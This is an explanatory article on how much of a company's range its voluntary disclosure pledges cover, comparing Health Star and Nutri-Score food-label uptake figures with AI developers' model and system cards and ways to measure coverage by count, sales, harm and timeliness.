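# How much of a company's range its voluntary disclosure pledges cover: product labels and AI safety reports

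## What does a disclosure pledge cover?

A disclosure pledge is a company's public promise to label its products, or to publish information about them, when no law requires it to. Food companies have pledged to provide nutrition labels, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have pledged to publish reports on the safety testing of their models. Some companies then disclose for only part of their range. Whether this breaks the pledge depends largely on how the pledge was worded.

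Suppose a company called Alder Foods sells ten packaged foods. Four breakfast cereals and two cereal bars carry the Alder brand, and four kinds of biscuit carry a second brand, Brightwell. The company announces that it will put nutrition ratings on "our products" within a year. A year later, the six Alder foods have ratings and the biscuits have none. A critic can fairly call the promise broken, since the biscuits are the company's products too. Alder Foods can reasonably reply that it never wrote "all". The promise would clearly have been broken if it had said "all our products", and clearly kept if it had said "our Alder-brand products".

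| Wording of the promise | Foods it applies to | Of these, rated | Share | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "all our products, within a year" | 10 | 6 | 60% | broken |
| "all Alder-brand products, within a year" | 6 | 6 | 100% | kept |
| "all our breakfast cereals, within a year" | 4 | 4 | 100% | kept |
| "all our breakfast cereals and biscuits, within a year" | 8 | 4 | 50% | broken |
| "all our products, within three years" | 10 | 6 | 60% | not yet due |

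A pledge's scope clause states which products the pledge applies to. These products are the in-scope set, and coverage is the share of them for which the company has made the promised disclosure. Every row of the table uses the same ten foods, six rated and four unrated, so a company can reach high coverage either by labelling more products or by pledging to label fewer.

Actual pledges tend to combine several limits on scope. When Kellogg adopted Nutri-Score, the colour-coded A-to-E label that France introduced in 2017, the trade outlet Just Food reported that the pledge covered only cereals and cereal bars sold in France under the Kellogg's and Vérival brands, all of which were to carry the label by the end of 2021. Whether the same cereal carries the label in Spain therefore doesn't affect whether Kellogg kept its pledge.

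Sometimes a government decides which products are in scope. The Health Star Rating, a score from half a star to five stars on the front of the packet, has been voluntary in Australia and New Zealand since 2014. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Health Star Rating system Implementation Guide* (2025) defines the "intended products" as packaged foods that must carry a nutrition panel and whose composition can vary. Eggs, sugar and plain bottled water may carry stars, but infant formula, kava and drinks above 0.5% alcohol must not carry them. Stars on the optional foods do not count towards the governments' targets, as the Australian Department of Health explains, so a water bottler could put five stars on every bottle without changing the official figure. A law also needs to define its scope. When Food Standards Australia New Zealand, or FSANZ (2026), assessed how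 a compulsory rating could work, it kept a similar division between foods on which the stars would be mandatory, voluntary or prohibited.

### Breadth, depth and timing

Coverage is how many of a company's products or models have a disclosure at all. Depth is how much information each disclosure contains, and timing is when it appears. A company can do well on one and badly on another, and a single score that combines them won't show which.

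The Australian health department encourages, but does not require, companies that adopt the stars to use them across their full range. A company that puts stars on one of its twenty mueslis breaks no rule, and its breadth is one in twenty. For AI, the equivalent measure is the number of models with a safety report, which is any public document in which a developer reports the safety testing of a particular model. A model is the trained program that produces the text or images. One report may cover several models, as OpenAI's report for GPT-5.6 does for the three models in that family, Sol, Terra and Luna.

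The amount of detail varies even among labelled foods. A packet may show the stars alone, the stars with the energy content, or the stars with energy, saturated fat, sugars and sodium, and each version counts as one labelled product. Energy content alone is no longer enough, because a notice to manufacturers from Health Star Rating (2024) withdrew permission for an icon that showed nothing else. AI reports can also cover one model in more depth than another. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) documents two models that anyone can download. A count of models covered would give two out of two, but OpenAI ran its tests for dangerous capabilities (in biology and chemistry, in hacking, and in the improvement of AI itself) on the larger one. Presumably the smaller model is safe if the stronger one stays below the danger thresholds. Most of the published scores support that inference,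 but on one set of competition mathematics problems, with tools allowed, the small model scored 98.7% and the large one 97.9%.

A company can keep its pledge with only part of its range covered if the deadline has not passed. Santé Publique France, the French public health agency, owns the Nutri-Score trademark, and its *Conditions of Use of the trademark « Nutri-Score »* (2024) allow a company 24 months from registration to put the logo on everything it has undertaken to label. A company with 2,000 or more separate items has 36 months, provided that 80% of them carry the logo by month 24. With exactly 2,000 items, 400 may still lack the logo after two years without any breach. For AI models, it can be unclear which date counts as the release. OpenAI published one report on GPT-5.6 for a limited preview, during which it continued testing, and another for the wider release. If it had published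 only the second, whether that report was late would depend on whether release is dated from the preview or from general availability.

### The levels at which a pledge binds

A pledge can cover a whole company, one brand, one product line, a single product or one version of a product. Alder Foods kept its promise for the Alder brand but not for the company as a whole. This need not involve bad faith, since the people who run a brand may have no say over its sister brands. But a shopper who hears that "Alder Foods labels its products" is still likely to think of the whole range.

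Companies commit to Nutri-Score brand by brand. Under Santé Publique France's conditions, a company that uses the logo must put it on all the products it markets under the brands it has registered, but it may leave other brands unregistered. The owner of a wholegrain cereal brand and a chocolate biscuit brand could therefore register only the cereal brand and still comply. A Luxembourg government regulation applies the same principle to the national market, so a company's commitment there covers all the foods it places on the Luxembourg market under the brand concerned.

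The version level is easy to overlook in food. Santé Publique France revised the formula behind the letters from 1 January 2024, though arrangements differed in some countries, and gave companies 24 months to switch. During that time, products already on the market could keep their old letters. If the new formula gives such a product a different letter, its old label still meets a promise to label every product in the brand, but not a promise to show every product's current rating.

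An AI developer's promise can similarly cover every model it makes, a family such as GPT-5.6, one named model, or each update to that model. The difference between the last two matters because a developer can change a model without renaming it. If it publishes a full report at launch but nothing when it updates the model three months later, it has kept a promise about the named model but broken a promise about each update.

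### Model cards and system cards

Most AI safety reports are called model cards or system cards. A group of researchers, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019. They recommended that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one to two pages. They complained that faults came to light only after people had begun to use the systems, and often through people the systems had failed. Commercial face-analysis software, for example, made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

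The template has nine sections, starting with basic details of the model and its intended uses, followed by the data and performance figures, and ending with ethical considerations and caveats. It emphasizes results broken down by group (age, race, sex and combinations of these), because an average can look good while the model fails some people badly. One entry lists uses for which the model is unsuitable, an idea taken from the warning labels on food and toys. Another asks for the model's version and how it differs from earlier ones, so the proposal assumed from the start that a card belongs to a version. It also allowed developers to keep proprietary training methods private.

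A system card describes a model together with the product around it, including the safeguards. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common comparison of the model to an engine, which goes nowhere without a chassis, wheels and steering. Meta introduced public system cards in 2022, with the ranking of Instagram posts as an early example. According to *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026), it did so because such a product may combine many models with product decisions and policies that no card on a single model can capture. Developers of large language models have since used system cards to report test results, explain their safeguards and justify the decision to release. Because developers write these cards about their own systems, Samadi treats them as an aid to outside scrutiny, not a substitute for an audit.

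The names "model card" and "system card" don't reliably indicate what a document contains. Google DeepMind's model cards often contain much of what OpenAI or Anthropic would put in a system card, such as the results of red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products. OpenAI usually writes system cards, but it chose "model card" for gpt-oss because other people would build the surrounding systems and decide how to keep them safe. An auditor who searched only for system cards would wrongly record the gpt-oss models as undocumented.

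### Why models are harder to count than packets

An auditor can pick up a packet of food and record whether it has the label, and the contents will not change on the shelf. Some cases are awkward, such as multipacks and one recipe sold in several sizes. With AI, it is often unclear what unit the auditor should check.

The gpt-oss release is a small example of this problem. It came in two sizes, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters (the numerical values that a model acquires in training). Each size can run at three levels of reasoning effort, which control how long the model works on a problem before answering. The release can therefore be counted as one release, two models or six configurations. These configurations can perform very differently. On a set of competition mathematics problems without tools, the larger model scored 56.3% at low effort and 95.8% at high effort. Developers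 also test different things at different settings. In an August 2026 report on updated GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI measured safety behaviour, such as the handling of disallowed requests, at the lowest effort available to users because, it said, this captures the vast majority of use. It measured capabilities at the maximum effort to find their upper limit. Both choices are defensible, but they mean that the safety and capability scores describe the same model at different effort settings.

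Fine-tuned variants add to the count. Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model, usually on narrower material, and it can change the model's abilities and which requests it refuses. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b itself to test whether an attacker could raise its biological, chemical or hacking skills to the level the company classes as "High". It concluded that an attacker could not, and it kept those variants private. Anyone who downloads the model can make others. Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, held more than 1.7 million by mid-2025, and over half of its repositories had incomplete documentation, according to Sidhpurwala and colleagues. No developer can be responsible for every variant that outsiders make, but a scope clause that reads "our models" leaves unclear whether a developer owes a separate report for each variant it releases itself.

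It may also be unclear whether a pledge covers products built on a model. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on another company's model adds its own instructions, data and filters, which may make the assistant safer or more dangerous than the model alone. The developer's pledge to report on its models would not cover the bank's assistant, and even a pledge to report on systems might cover the developer's own chatbot but not the bank's assistant.

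Updates are probably the most troublesome case, because a product's name may stay the same while the model behind it changes. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI as saying that system cards describe safety metrics at launch. OpenAI reports later changes in several forms. In autumn 2026, its *Deployment safety* page listed full system cards, addenda to earlier cards and dated updates. GPT-6 Cyber had its own system card, but GPT-6.1 Terra appeared in an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra. An auditor who accepts any published safety testing would count Terra as covered, while one who requires a separate report for every named model would not.

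## How is coverage measured?

To measure coverage, an auditor lists the products they consider in scope, checks each one for the promised disclosure, and divides the number that have it by the total. Two careful auditors can reach different answers for the same market in the same year, mostly because they listed different products.

### The official count of Health Stars

The governments of Australia and New Zealand counted Health Star labels each year from 2023 to 2025. Health Star Rating (2026), published that January, reports the count for November 2025. In Australia, Food Standards Australia New Zealand (FSANZ) found stars on 10,764 of 27,939 intended products, an uptake of 39%. In New Zealand, the government regulator New Zealand Food Safety found them on 6,834 of 19,021, or 36%.

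FSANZ began with range files, which list the products that a retailer stocks. They came from Aldi, Coles, Woolworths and Metcash, a wholesaler that supplies independent grocers. A product sold at both Coles and Woolworths appears in two files, so FSANZ removed duplicates. It also removed non-food items. It excluded Easter, Christmas and other festive products because the files might not include all seasonal foods.

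It then sorted the remaining products into intended, permitted (optional) and prohibited foods. Most foods are easy to classify, but many supermarket products are borderline. Plain whole canned tomatoes are intended because they sit on the shelf beside canned tomatoes with added ingredients. Packaged egg whites and frozen filled rolls are also intended, but eggs in their shells and fresh filled rolls are not.

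FSANZ used two sources to find out which products had the label. Brand owners sent in label information, and in October and November FSANZ collected images at an Aldi, a Coles and a Woolworths in the Australian Capital Territory. The sources yielded 11,537 products with stars, including the 10,764 intended ones. The rest don't count towards the 39%. They included 654 permitted foods and 16 sports foods that should not have had stars.

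The fraction's denominator therefore comes from the retailers' files, while its numerator depends on what companies submitted and what three stores had on their shelves. If a small producer's chutney is in a range file and has stars on the jar, but the producer sent FSANZ nothing and none of the three stores stocked it, FSANZ would count it as unlabelled. Such errors can only lower the measured coverage.

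It is hard to tell how many labelled products the count misses. Health Star Rating (2024), the report on the 2023 count, describes an FSANZ audit of 808 products for which brand owners had supplied data. The data wrongly showed six of them as having no stars, an error rate of 0.7%. This suggests the companies' submissions were largely accurate, but it doesn't show how many labelled products were missing from both sources.

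New Zealand Food Safety avoided this mismatch by taking both numbers from one database. GS1, the organisation behind product barcodes, keeps images and label text for about 62,000 packaged foods that are or were on sale in New Zealand. The regulator used the 26,542 that shoppers had bought in the previous 12 months, again excluding festive products. It classified most of them by category and checked 5,599 products in mixed categories individually. GS1 also checked the shelves of four supermarkets between July and September 2025 to find labels missing from the database, and added or updated 1,097 records.

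The database covers products that make up an estimated 90% or more of packaged food sales in the country. This figure measures how complete the database is, not the share of sales that came from products with stars.

Because the New Zealand report gives totals for all three groups of food, it is possible to work out what uptake would have been with a different in-scope set:

| Foods in the denominator | With stars | Total | Uptake |
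|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 6,834 | 19,021 | 36% |
| Intended and permitted | 7,307 | 22,379 | 33% |
| Intended, permitted and prohibited | 7,307 | 26,542 | 28% |

The last row would be an unreasonable measure because over 90% of the prohibited products were alcoholic drinks or extensions of alcoholic brands, and their makers would lower the score by obeying the rules. The second row is more defensible, and officials in both countries used its denominator before 2023. Their figure for Australia in June 2018 was 31%, or 5,448 products.

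Health Star Rating warns against comparing that 31% with the official 32% for November 2023. The two percentages are based on lists of very different lengths. If 5,448 products made up 31%, the 2018 list held only about 17,500 foods, even though it included the permitted ones. The 2023 list held 27,590 intended foods alone. The number of labelled intended products in 2023 was 8,864, well above the 2018 total for all labelled products, but the share barely changed because the list was also longer. Some of the increase in labelled products may come from the more thorough search.

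### Why the figures for 2023 disagree

Published figures for Australian uptake in 2023 range from 32% to 39%. The official figure is the lowest, and the others all come from FoodSwitch, a database of packaged foods maintained by the George Institute for Global Health, a medical research organisation. Every year the institute's trained staff photograph the packaged foods on the shelves of four large retailers in Sydney (Aldi, Coles, IGA and Woolworths). Other staff then record from the photographs whether each pack has stars.

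*Food industry failing to meet Government's Health Star Rating targets* (The George Institute for Global Health, 2023) gives a headline figure of 36% of intended products carrying the rating, based on surveys between March and June. The announcement does not give the counts behind the percentage.

*Voluntary versus mandatory food labels, Australia* (Jones, Maganja and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest figure, with the label on 8,572 of 22,147 products, or 39%. This count includes 363 products that showed only the energy icon, the variant that manufacturers had to phase out. Without them, the count is 8,209, or 37%.

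A second figure of 37% is calculated slightly differently. *Selective industry adoption of a voluntary front-of-pack nutrition label* (Keaney, Maganja and colleagues, 2024) compares uptake at each star score, which requires a single score for every product. It therefore excludes 230 products, mainly variety packs and meal kits, that showed several ratings or lacked the necessary information. It also counts packs with only the energy icon as unlabelled. That leaves 8,193 of 21,917 products with stars. The paper sometimes gives the total as 21,197, but this looks like a slip, because 22,147 minus 230 is 21,917 and the smaller total would give 39%.

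| Figure for 2023 | With stars | Total | Uptake | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Star Rating | 8,864 | 27,590 | 32% | Intended products in four retailers' range files, November |
| The George Institute for Global Health | not given | not given | 36% | Intended products in FoodSwitch store surveys |
| Keaney and colleagues | 8,193 | 21,917 | 37% | FoodSwitch products with a single star score |
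| Jones and colleagues, stars only | 8,209 | 22,147 | 37% | FoodSwitch products, without energy-only packs |
| Jones and colleagues, all variants | 8,572 | 22,147 | 39% | The same products, with energy-only packs |

The official count has the most labelled products in the table but the lowest percentage. Almost all the disagreement comes from the denominator, because the range files produced about 5,400 more intended products than the Sydney surveys. Dividing the official 8,864 labelled products by the FoodSwitch total of 22,147 intended products would give 40%.

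Some of the extra products are probably ones that the surveyed stores did not stock, because a range file can include foods that only some branches sell. The classifications also differ slightly. For example, FSANZ treats chewing gum as an intended product, whereas Jones and colleagues left it out. Neither list is clearly right. If foods with limited distribution are less likely to have stars, a survey of a few large stores will overstate uptake. The official count will understate uptake if FSANZ misses labels on these foods, and both errors could occur at once.

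Whether the energy icon counts as uptake also changes the apparent trend. Jones and colleagues found that uptake fell from 42% in 2021 to 39% in 2023 when packs with only the energy icon were included, but the share of products with actual stars was 37% in both years. The apparent decline came from manufacturers dropping the energy-only version of the label, which was defunct.

Separate counts sometimes agree. In New Zealand, a University of Auckland analysis from mid-2023 put uptake at 30.4%, almost the same as the official 30% for that November (Castles, 2024, *Health Star Ratings uptake on packaged food fall short of targets*). In Australia, the official figure was four points below the George Institute's in 2023 but two points above it in 2025, when the official figure was 39% and the institute's was 37% (SBS, 2025). Because the gap changed direction, no fixed adjustment will convert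 one series into the other. The safest way to judge change over time is to use a single series.

Coverage can also be measured among only new or updated products. *An investigation of the change in alignment between the Health Star Rating* reports that stars appeared on 24.2% of the foods and drinks that companies released or updated in Australia between November 2020 and June 2023. A muesli sold unchanged since 2019 would be in the FoodSwitch total but not in this one. The 24.2% therefore reflects companies' recent decisions more than what a shopper would see in the aisle.

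### Counting products, sales or harm

All these figures give each product the same weight, however much it sells. A company could therefore raise its figure more by labelling five slow-selling soups than by labelling the country's best-selling biscuit. The governments chose this method deliberately. According to Health Star Rating, counting product lines shows how many foods have the label regardless of market share, and encourages companies to label slow sellers as well as popular foods. The same food in two pack sizes normally counts as two products.

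Weighting products by sales answers a different question, namely how much of what people buy carries the label. Weighting them by harm gives the share of the damage that comes from labelled products. The formulas are:

- Coverage by count = number of products with the disclosure ÷ number of products in scope
- Coverage by sales = sales of products with the disclosure ÷ sales of all products in scope
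- Coverage by harm = estimated harm from products with the disclosure ÷ estimated harm from all products in scope
- Selectivity = coverage by count − coverage by harm

The first three measures are the same fraction with different weights. Coverage is the sum of *w* × *d* over all the products in scope, divided by the sum of *w*, where *w* is a product's weight and *d* is 1 if the product has the disclosure and 0 if it doesn't. For coverage by count, every weight is 1.

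Alder Foods, the invented company that labels its six cereals and bars but not its four biscuits, shows how widely the results can differ. Suppose it sells $100 million of food a year and nutritionists have scored the total harm from its range at 100 units.

| | Six labelled foods | Four unlabelled foods | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Sales | $40 million | $60 million | 40% |
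| Harm | 20 units | 80 units | 20% |

Alder Foods can truthfully announce that 60% of its products have the label, even though 80% of the harm comes from the unlabelled ones. Its selectivity is its coverage by count (60%) minus its coverage by harm (20%), or 40 percentage points. If it had labelled only the biscuits, coverage by count would be 40%, coverage by harm would be 80%, and selectivity would be −40 points.

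The 40 points of selectivity have two causes. Coverage by sales is 20 points below coverage by count because the biscuits sell better than the cereals, and coverage by harm is another 20 points lower because the biscuits do more harm per dollar. If the biscuits did only as much harm per dollar as the cereals, coverage by harm would be 40% and selectivity would still be 20 points, so selectivity alone doesn't prove that the company is hiding its worst foods. An auditor should also publish coverage by sales, to separate a company that leaves out its unhealthiest products from one that leaves out its biggest sellers.

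Selectivity also can't be interpreted without the coverage figure. A company that labels all its products has a selectivity of zero, because both kinds of coverage are 100%, but so does a company that labels none. At 60% coverage by count, selectivity can range from minus 40 to plus 60 percentage points.

For food, the difficult part is estimating harm. An auditor can start with star ratings, calculating them for products that don't display them. Keaney and colleagues did this from the other information on the pack, estimating the fibre or fruit content where the pack did not give it, and found that low-scoring foods were less likely to show their stars. But a star rating describes a food's composition, not how much of it people eat. Measuring harm would require combining the two and deciding how much worse a one-star food is than a three-star one.

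### Selective disclosure in a study of 4,750 companies

The idea of subtracting one coverage figure from the other comes from research on pollution. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) is a study of greenwashing, in which a company makes itself look more environmentally responsible than it is. It examined which companies publish figures for their relatively harmless effects on the environment but not for the serious ones. The sample was 4,750 listed companies headquartered in 45 countries, over the years 2004 to 2007.

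The items counted were environmental indicators, such as a company's water use or its carbon dioxide emissions in tons. The data came from Trucost, a firm that estimates companies' environmental impact. Trucost divided each company's revenue among 464 industries and used pollution registers to work out which of more than 700 indicators applied to those industries. Each company therefore had its own set of in-scope indicators, which it could not narrow by wording a pledge carefully. Trucost then searched the company's reports and website for each indicator. It accepted only figures for worldwide operations, so an admission that a factory released some arsenic did not count.

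A company's absolute disclosure ratio is the share of relevant indicators that it disclosed. Its weighted disclosure ratio is the share of the total cost to society from its pollution and resource use that the disclosed indicators account for. To calculate that cost, Trucost estimated the quantity of each pollutant or resource and multiplied it by a cost per unit, for example $31 for a ton of greenhouse gas. The study calls the absolute ratio minus the weighted ratio the selective disclosure magnitude.

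In one worked example, a company has two relevant indicators. Its greenhouse gases do $300,000 of damage, and the arsenic it releases into waterways does $700,000. If it discloses only the greenhouse gases, the absolute ratio is 0.5 and the weighted ratio is 0.3, so the magnitude is 0.5 minus 0.3, or 0.2. If it discloses only the arsenic, the magnitude is 0.5 minus 0.7, or −0.2. In a more extreme example, a company discloses 99 of its 100 indicators, but the undisclosed one does 10,000 times as much damage as each of the others. The absolute ratio is 0.99 and the weighted ratio is about 0.01, so the magnitude is 0.98.

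Applied to products instead of indicators, these formulas give Alder Foods an absolute ratio (coverage by count) of 0.6, a weighted ratio (coverage by harm) of 0.2 and a magnitude (selectivity) of 0.4. The study does not cover how companies choose which products to label. Under its original formulas, a car maker that published every figure for its factories could score perfectly without disclosing anything about individual cars.

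In an earlier working paper from the same project, Marquis and Toffel report an average magnitude of −0.10, so the disclosed indicators tended to account for a larger share of the environmental damage than of the list of indicators. Companies that did more environmental damage were also less selective. A company one standard deviation worse on environmental performance had a magnitude about 0.10 lower, and this pattern was stronger in countries with more environmental campaign groups per head or better protection of civil liberties. Marquis and Toffel's explanation is that heavy polluters expect scrutiny and would be harmed if caught in a misleading disclosure.

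This is plausible, but the data can't rule out a simpler explanation. The measure of a company's environmental performance and the weights in the disclosure ratio are both based on Trucost's estimates of environmental damage. Greenhouse gases account for most of the damage from steel and cement, so a producer that reports only its greenhouse gas emissions will look both dirty and unselective in what it discloses. Marquis and Toffel allowed for differences between industries, but only in broad groups. Trucost also based its estimates largely on revenue and industry averages, not on what each company emitted, so it could assign an unusually clean cement plant much the same damage as a dirty one of the same size.

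Marquis and Toffel gave a score of zero both to companies that disclosed nothing and to those that disclosed everything, so they repeated the analysis without the companies that had disclosed nothing. The results were nearly identical.

### Coverage when reports arrive late

A safety report on an AI model can appear weeks after people start using the model, so an auditor also has to decide how to treat late reports.

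A hypothetical AI developer has pledged to publish a safety report for every model it releases. It releases eight models over about a year and keeps each on sale for 100 days. It publishes five of the reports, including the flagship's, on release day and a sixth 30 days late. It never publishes reports for the other two models.

| Measure | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Report on release day | 5 ÷ 8 | 62.5% |
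| Report at any time | 6 ÷ 8 | 75% |
| Model-days with a report | 570 ÷ 800 | 71.25% |
| Flagship only | 1 ÷ 1 | 100% |

A model-day is one model on sale for one day. The eight models were on sale for 800 model-days. The five on-time reports covered 500 of these and the late one covered 70, for a total of 570, or 71.25%. If the late report had taken 90 days instead of 30, coverage by model-days would have dropped to 63.75%, while the other three figures would have stayed the same.

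The fairest measure depends on the wording of the pledge. If the developer promised reports at release, it kept its promise for five models and broke it for three, so 62.5% is the figure to use. If it gave no deadline, 75% is fairer, though a pledge without a deadline is weak. Counting model-days is useful for comparing developers because it distinguishes a report that is a day late from one that is three months late. But it gives every day equal weight, which may be too generous to late reports if most customers choose a model in its first few weeks.

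The 100% figure is correct for the flagship. It misleads readers only if they take it to cover the company's whole range, which is an easy mistake to make when an index scores one model per company.

A narrower scope clause would raise these numbers too. If the two models without reports were updates, and the developer had pledged to report only on new models, coverage would be 83% on release day and 100% eventually. The auditor would also have no equivalent of a supermarket's range file, so they would have to build the list of models themselves and might have to rely on the developer's own announcements.

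For AI, the equivalent of coverage by sales is coverage by use. If the two unreported models handled 2% of customers' requests, the gap would matter much less than if they handled half, but outsiders would normally need the developer's data to find out the share. Coverage by harm is even harder to measure. An auditor can estimate the missing rating of an intended food without stars from the nutrition panel on the back, but to estimate the harm from the two models without safety reports, the auditor would need the missing test results.

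## How much of their range do food companies label?

Uptake varies widely between companies, which a single figure for the whole market doesn't show. In 2023, McCain Foods had Health Stars on all its intended products in the Australian supermarkets that the George Institute surveyed, while the confectionery maker Mondelēz had them on none. The George Institute's *FoodSwitch* (2023) reports uptake for each of the 20 largest manufacturers and retailers by sales.

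Each year, the institute's staff survey four Sydney supermarkets and record each packet's label, maker, ingredients and nutrition panel. They identify products by barcode, so a drink sold in two stores counts once.

Researchers also give every food a star score. They use the rating on the pack if there is one, and otherwise calculate it with the official formula. They place the food in one of six groups, such as cheese or dairy drinks, and give it points for energy, saturated fat, sugar and sodium per 100 grams. They then subtract points for protein, fibre, and fruit, vegetable, nut and legume content, and convert the result into stars.

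Australian packs need not list fibre or fruit content, so the researchers estimated them. This could bias the results, because only the scores of foods without stars depend on the estimates. If the estimates are too low, those foods will look less healthy than they are. But the bias is probably small. *Uptake of Australia's Health Star Rating System* (Jones, Shahid and Neal, 2018) reports that in 2017 the unlabelled own-brand foods at Coles and Woolworths scored at least as well as the labelled ones, although the researchers scored these unlabelled foods by the same method.

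### Uptake since 2014

The researchers treat uptake in 2014, the scheme's first year, as zero because they were not yet recording the label systematically. By 2017 they found it on 4,348 of 15,767 eligible products. *Uptake of Australia's Health Star Rating System 2014–2019* (Shahid, Neal and Jones, 2020) reports it on 7,118 of 17,477 in 2019. The Covid pandemic prevented a survey in 2020.

| Survey year | Stars or energy icon | Stars only |
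|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0% (assumed) | 0% (assumed) |
| 2017 | 28% | 24% |
| 2019 | 41% | 34% |
| 2021 | 42% | 37% |
| 2023 | 39% | 37% |

The George Institute's *Mandatory Health Star Ratings now on the agenda* (2025) says uptake fell from a peak of 40% in 2019 to 37% in 2025. But the 2019 figure includes packs that showed only the energy icon, which the institute has since stopped counting. If only packs with stars are counted, uptake rose by about three percentage points between 2019 and 2021 and has barely changed since.

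Shahid and colleagues calculated that the share of products with stars would reach about 70% in 2024 if it kept growing by 6.8 percentage points a year. They doubted that growth would continue at that rate, because supermarket chains had accounted for most of it and had few own-brand foods left to label. The actual share in 2024 was about 36%.

Uptake looked higher when totals were given without the number of eligible products. In June 2018, government ministers announced that more than 10,300 products had displayed the label. The George Institute also keeps a larger database, which adds products submitted by companies and by users of its phone app. Jones and colleagues reported in 2018 that 7,922 products in this database had carried the label since the scheme began, or 14% of the 54,798 eligible products, some of which were no longer on sale.

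### Which foods have stars

Companies are more likely to show a food's star rating when the rating is high. In the 2023 survey, Keaney and colleagues found the label on 61% of five-star foods and 16% of half-star foods. It appeared on 53% of foods with 3.5 stars or more and 24% of those with three stars or fewer.

Going by these percentages, foods with at least 3.5 stars made up a little under half of the 21,917 products in the sample but about two-thirds of those with a label. Labelled foods averaged 3.4 stars and unlabelled ones 2.4, so a shopper who judged only by the labels would overestimate the average for all products, which was about 2.8.

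The pattern was the same in earlier years. In 2017, companies showed the stars on 9% of one-star foods and 40% of 4.5-star foods. By 2019 these shares had risen to 14% and 56%, and the gap between them had grown from 31 to 42 percentage points. Comparisons with 2023 are less exact because the scoring formula changed in 2020. The biscuit maker Arnott's, for example, averaged 1.5 stars in 2019 under the new formula. Under the old one, its foods that showed stars had averaged 2.7 and the others 1.9.

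Companies select partly by type of food. In 2023, 78% of breakfast cereals had star labels, compared with 12% of confectionery. The cereals averaged 4.1 stars and the confectionery 1.2. But average scores don't explain all the differences in labelling. Pizzas averaged 3.1 stars and special-diet foods 3.4, yet 66% of the pizzas had the label and only 18% of the special-diet foods did.

Selection within a category is a bigger problem for shoppers, who need the stars to compare similar foods. In 2019, Shahid and colleagues found that foods labelled with stars scored significantly higher than the rest in 12 of 15 categories. The difference was only 0.2 stars for bread and bakery products but 1.8 for non-alcoholic drinks, where labelled drinks averaged 4.1 stars and the others 2.3.

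Many low-scoring drinks and sweets carried the energy icon instead. The scheme's guide to manufacturers suggested using the icon alone on packs too small for the full label. But drinks and confectionery made up 54% of the 1,260 products that showed only the icon in 2019, and about 70% of the 1,260 would have scored two stars or fewer. By using the icon, a company could join the scheme without displaying a poor rating, and its icon-only products count as much as fully labelled ones in any coverage figure that includes them.

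A company that decides to label a food might also improve it first, which would raise its star score. One study in New Zealand found that the sodium content of foods with stars fell by 5% between 2014 and 2016, while that of other foods rose by 3%. A change of this size could explain only a small part of a one-star difference.

The Heart Foundation, which monitored the scheme for the government, estimated coverage by sales for 2018, which the George Institute's surveys can't measure. According to Shahid and colleagues, it found the label on 30.5% of eligible products, or 37.9% when weighted by sales, so labelled products sold somewhat better than average. Both figures include the energy icon, however, so popular soft drinks may account for part of the difference. The figures also don't show how sales were divided between high-scoring and low-scoring foods.

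### Coverage by company

The 2018 and 2020 papers list results for individual companies, and the table below shows 13 of these companies. Coverage includes packs with only the energy icon. The average scores compare foods that displayed stars with all the company's other eligible foods, including those with only the icon. The figures for supermarket chains are for their own brands.

| Company | Coverage, 2017 | Average stars, 2017 (starred / other) | Coverage, 2019 | Average stars, 2019 (starred / other) |
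|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCain | 13% | 3.8 / 3.0 | 97% | 3.7 / 3.5 |
| Coles | 86% | 3.0 / 3.0 | 92% | 3.0 / 3.0 |
| Simplot | 67% | 4.0 / 3.5 | 89% | 4.0 / 3.0 |
| Woolworths | 76% | 3.2 / 3.6 | 88% | 3.3 / 3.5 |
| Aldi | 31% | 3.5 / 2.6 | 82% | 3.2 / 2.4 |
| Nestlé | 66% | 4.0 / 1.5 | 78% | 3.9 / 1.4 |
| Coca-Cola Amatil | 76% | 3.5 / 2.1 | 75% | none starred / 2.0 |
| Mars | 20% | 3.5 / 2.3 | 74% | 3.5 / 1.3 |
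| Campbell Arnott's | 37% | 2.5 / 2.5 | 70% | 2.7 / 1.9 |
| Unilever | 40% | 3.3 / 1.9 | 64% | 3.4 / 2.0 |
| George Weston Foods | 26% | 3.9 / 2.4 | 51% | 3.8 / 1.9 |
| IGA | 1% | 5.0 / 2.9 | 0% | none starred / 2.6 |
| Mondelēz | 0% | none starred / 1.3 | 0% | none starred / 1.3 |

Nestlé had the widest gap in 2019, at 2.5 stars. Medical Xpress reported that the company put stars on its Uncle Tobys breakfast cereals, which averaged 3.9, but not on its confectionery, which averaged 1.4. Some of the confectionery probably had the energy icon, which would help explain why Nestlé's coverage was still 78%.

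In 2019, Coca-Cola Amatil had the label on 75% of its drinks, but all of those labels were the icon, without stars. In 2023, when The George Institute no longer counted the icon, it found stars on 69% of the company's drinks. Star ratings had therefore risen from none to 69%, even though the coverage figure fell. The stricter definition may also partly explain the lower 2023 figures for Nestlé (55%) and Mars (57%). The increases at Arnott's, to 87%, and at the Smith's Snackfood Company, from 26% to 98%, must be real, because the stricter definition could only have reduced them.

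In 2017, starred foods outscored the rest at every listed company that put stars on only some of its foods, except Coles, Woolworths and Campbell Arnott's. At Coles the two groups had the same average, and at Woolworths the foods without stars scored 0.4 higher, so neither chain seems to have been hiding its worst ratings. Shahid and colleagues suggest that supermarkets label more consistently because they depend less than most manufacturers on any one product or brand. A shopper put off a Coles own-brand biscuit by its low rating may well buy another biscuit at Coles.

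This can't be the whole explanation, because other supermarket chains behaved differently. IGA had the label on one of its 151 own-brand products in 2017 and on none of 161 in 2019. Aldi expanded its coverage rapidly between the two surveys, but in 2019 its labelled foods still scored 0.8 stars higher than its other foods.

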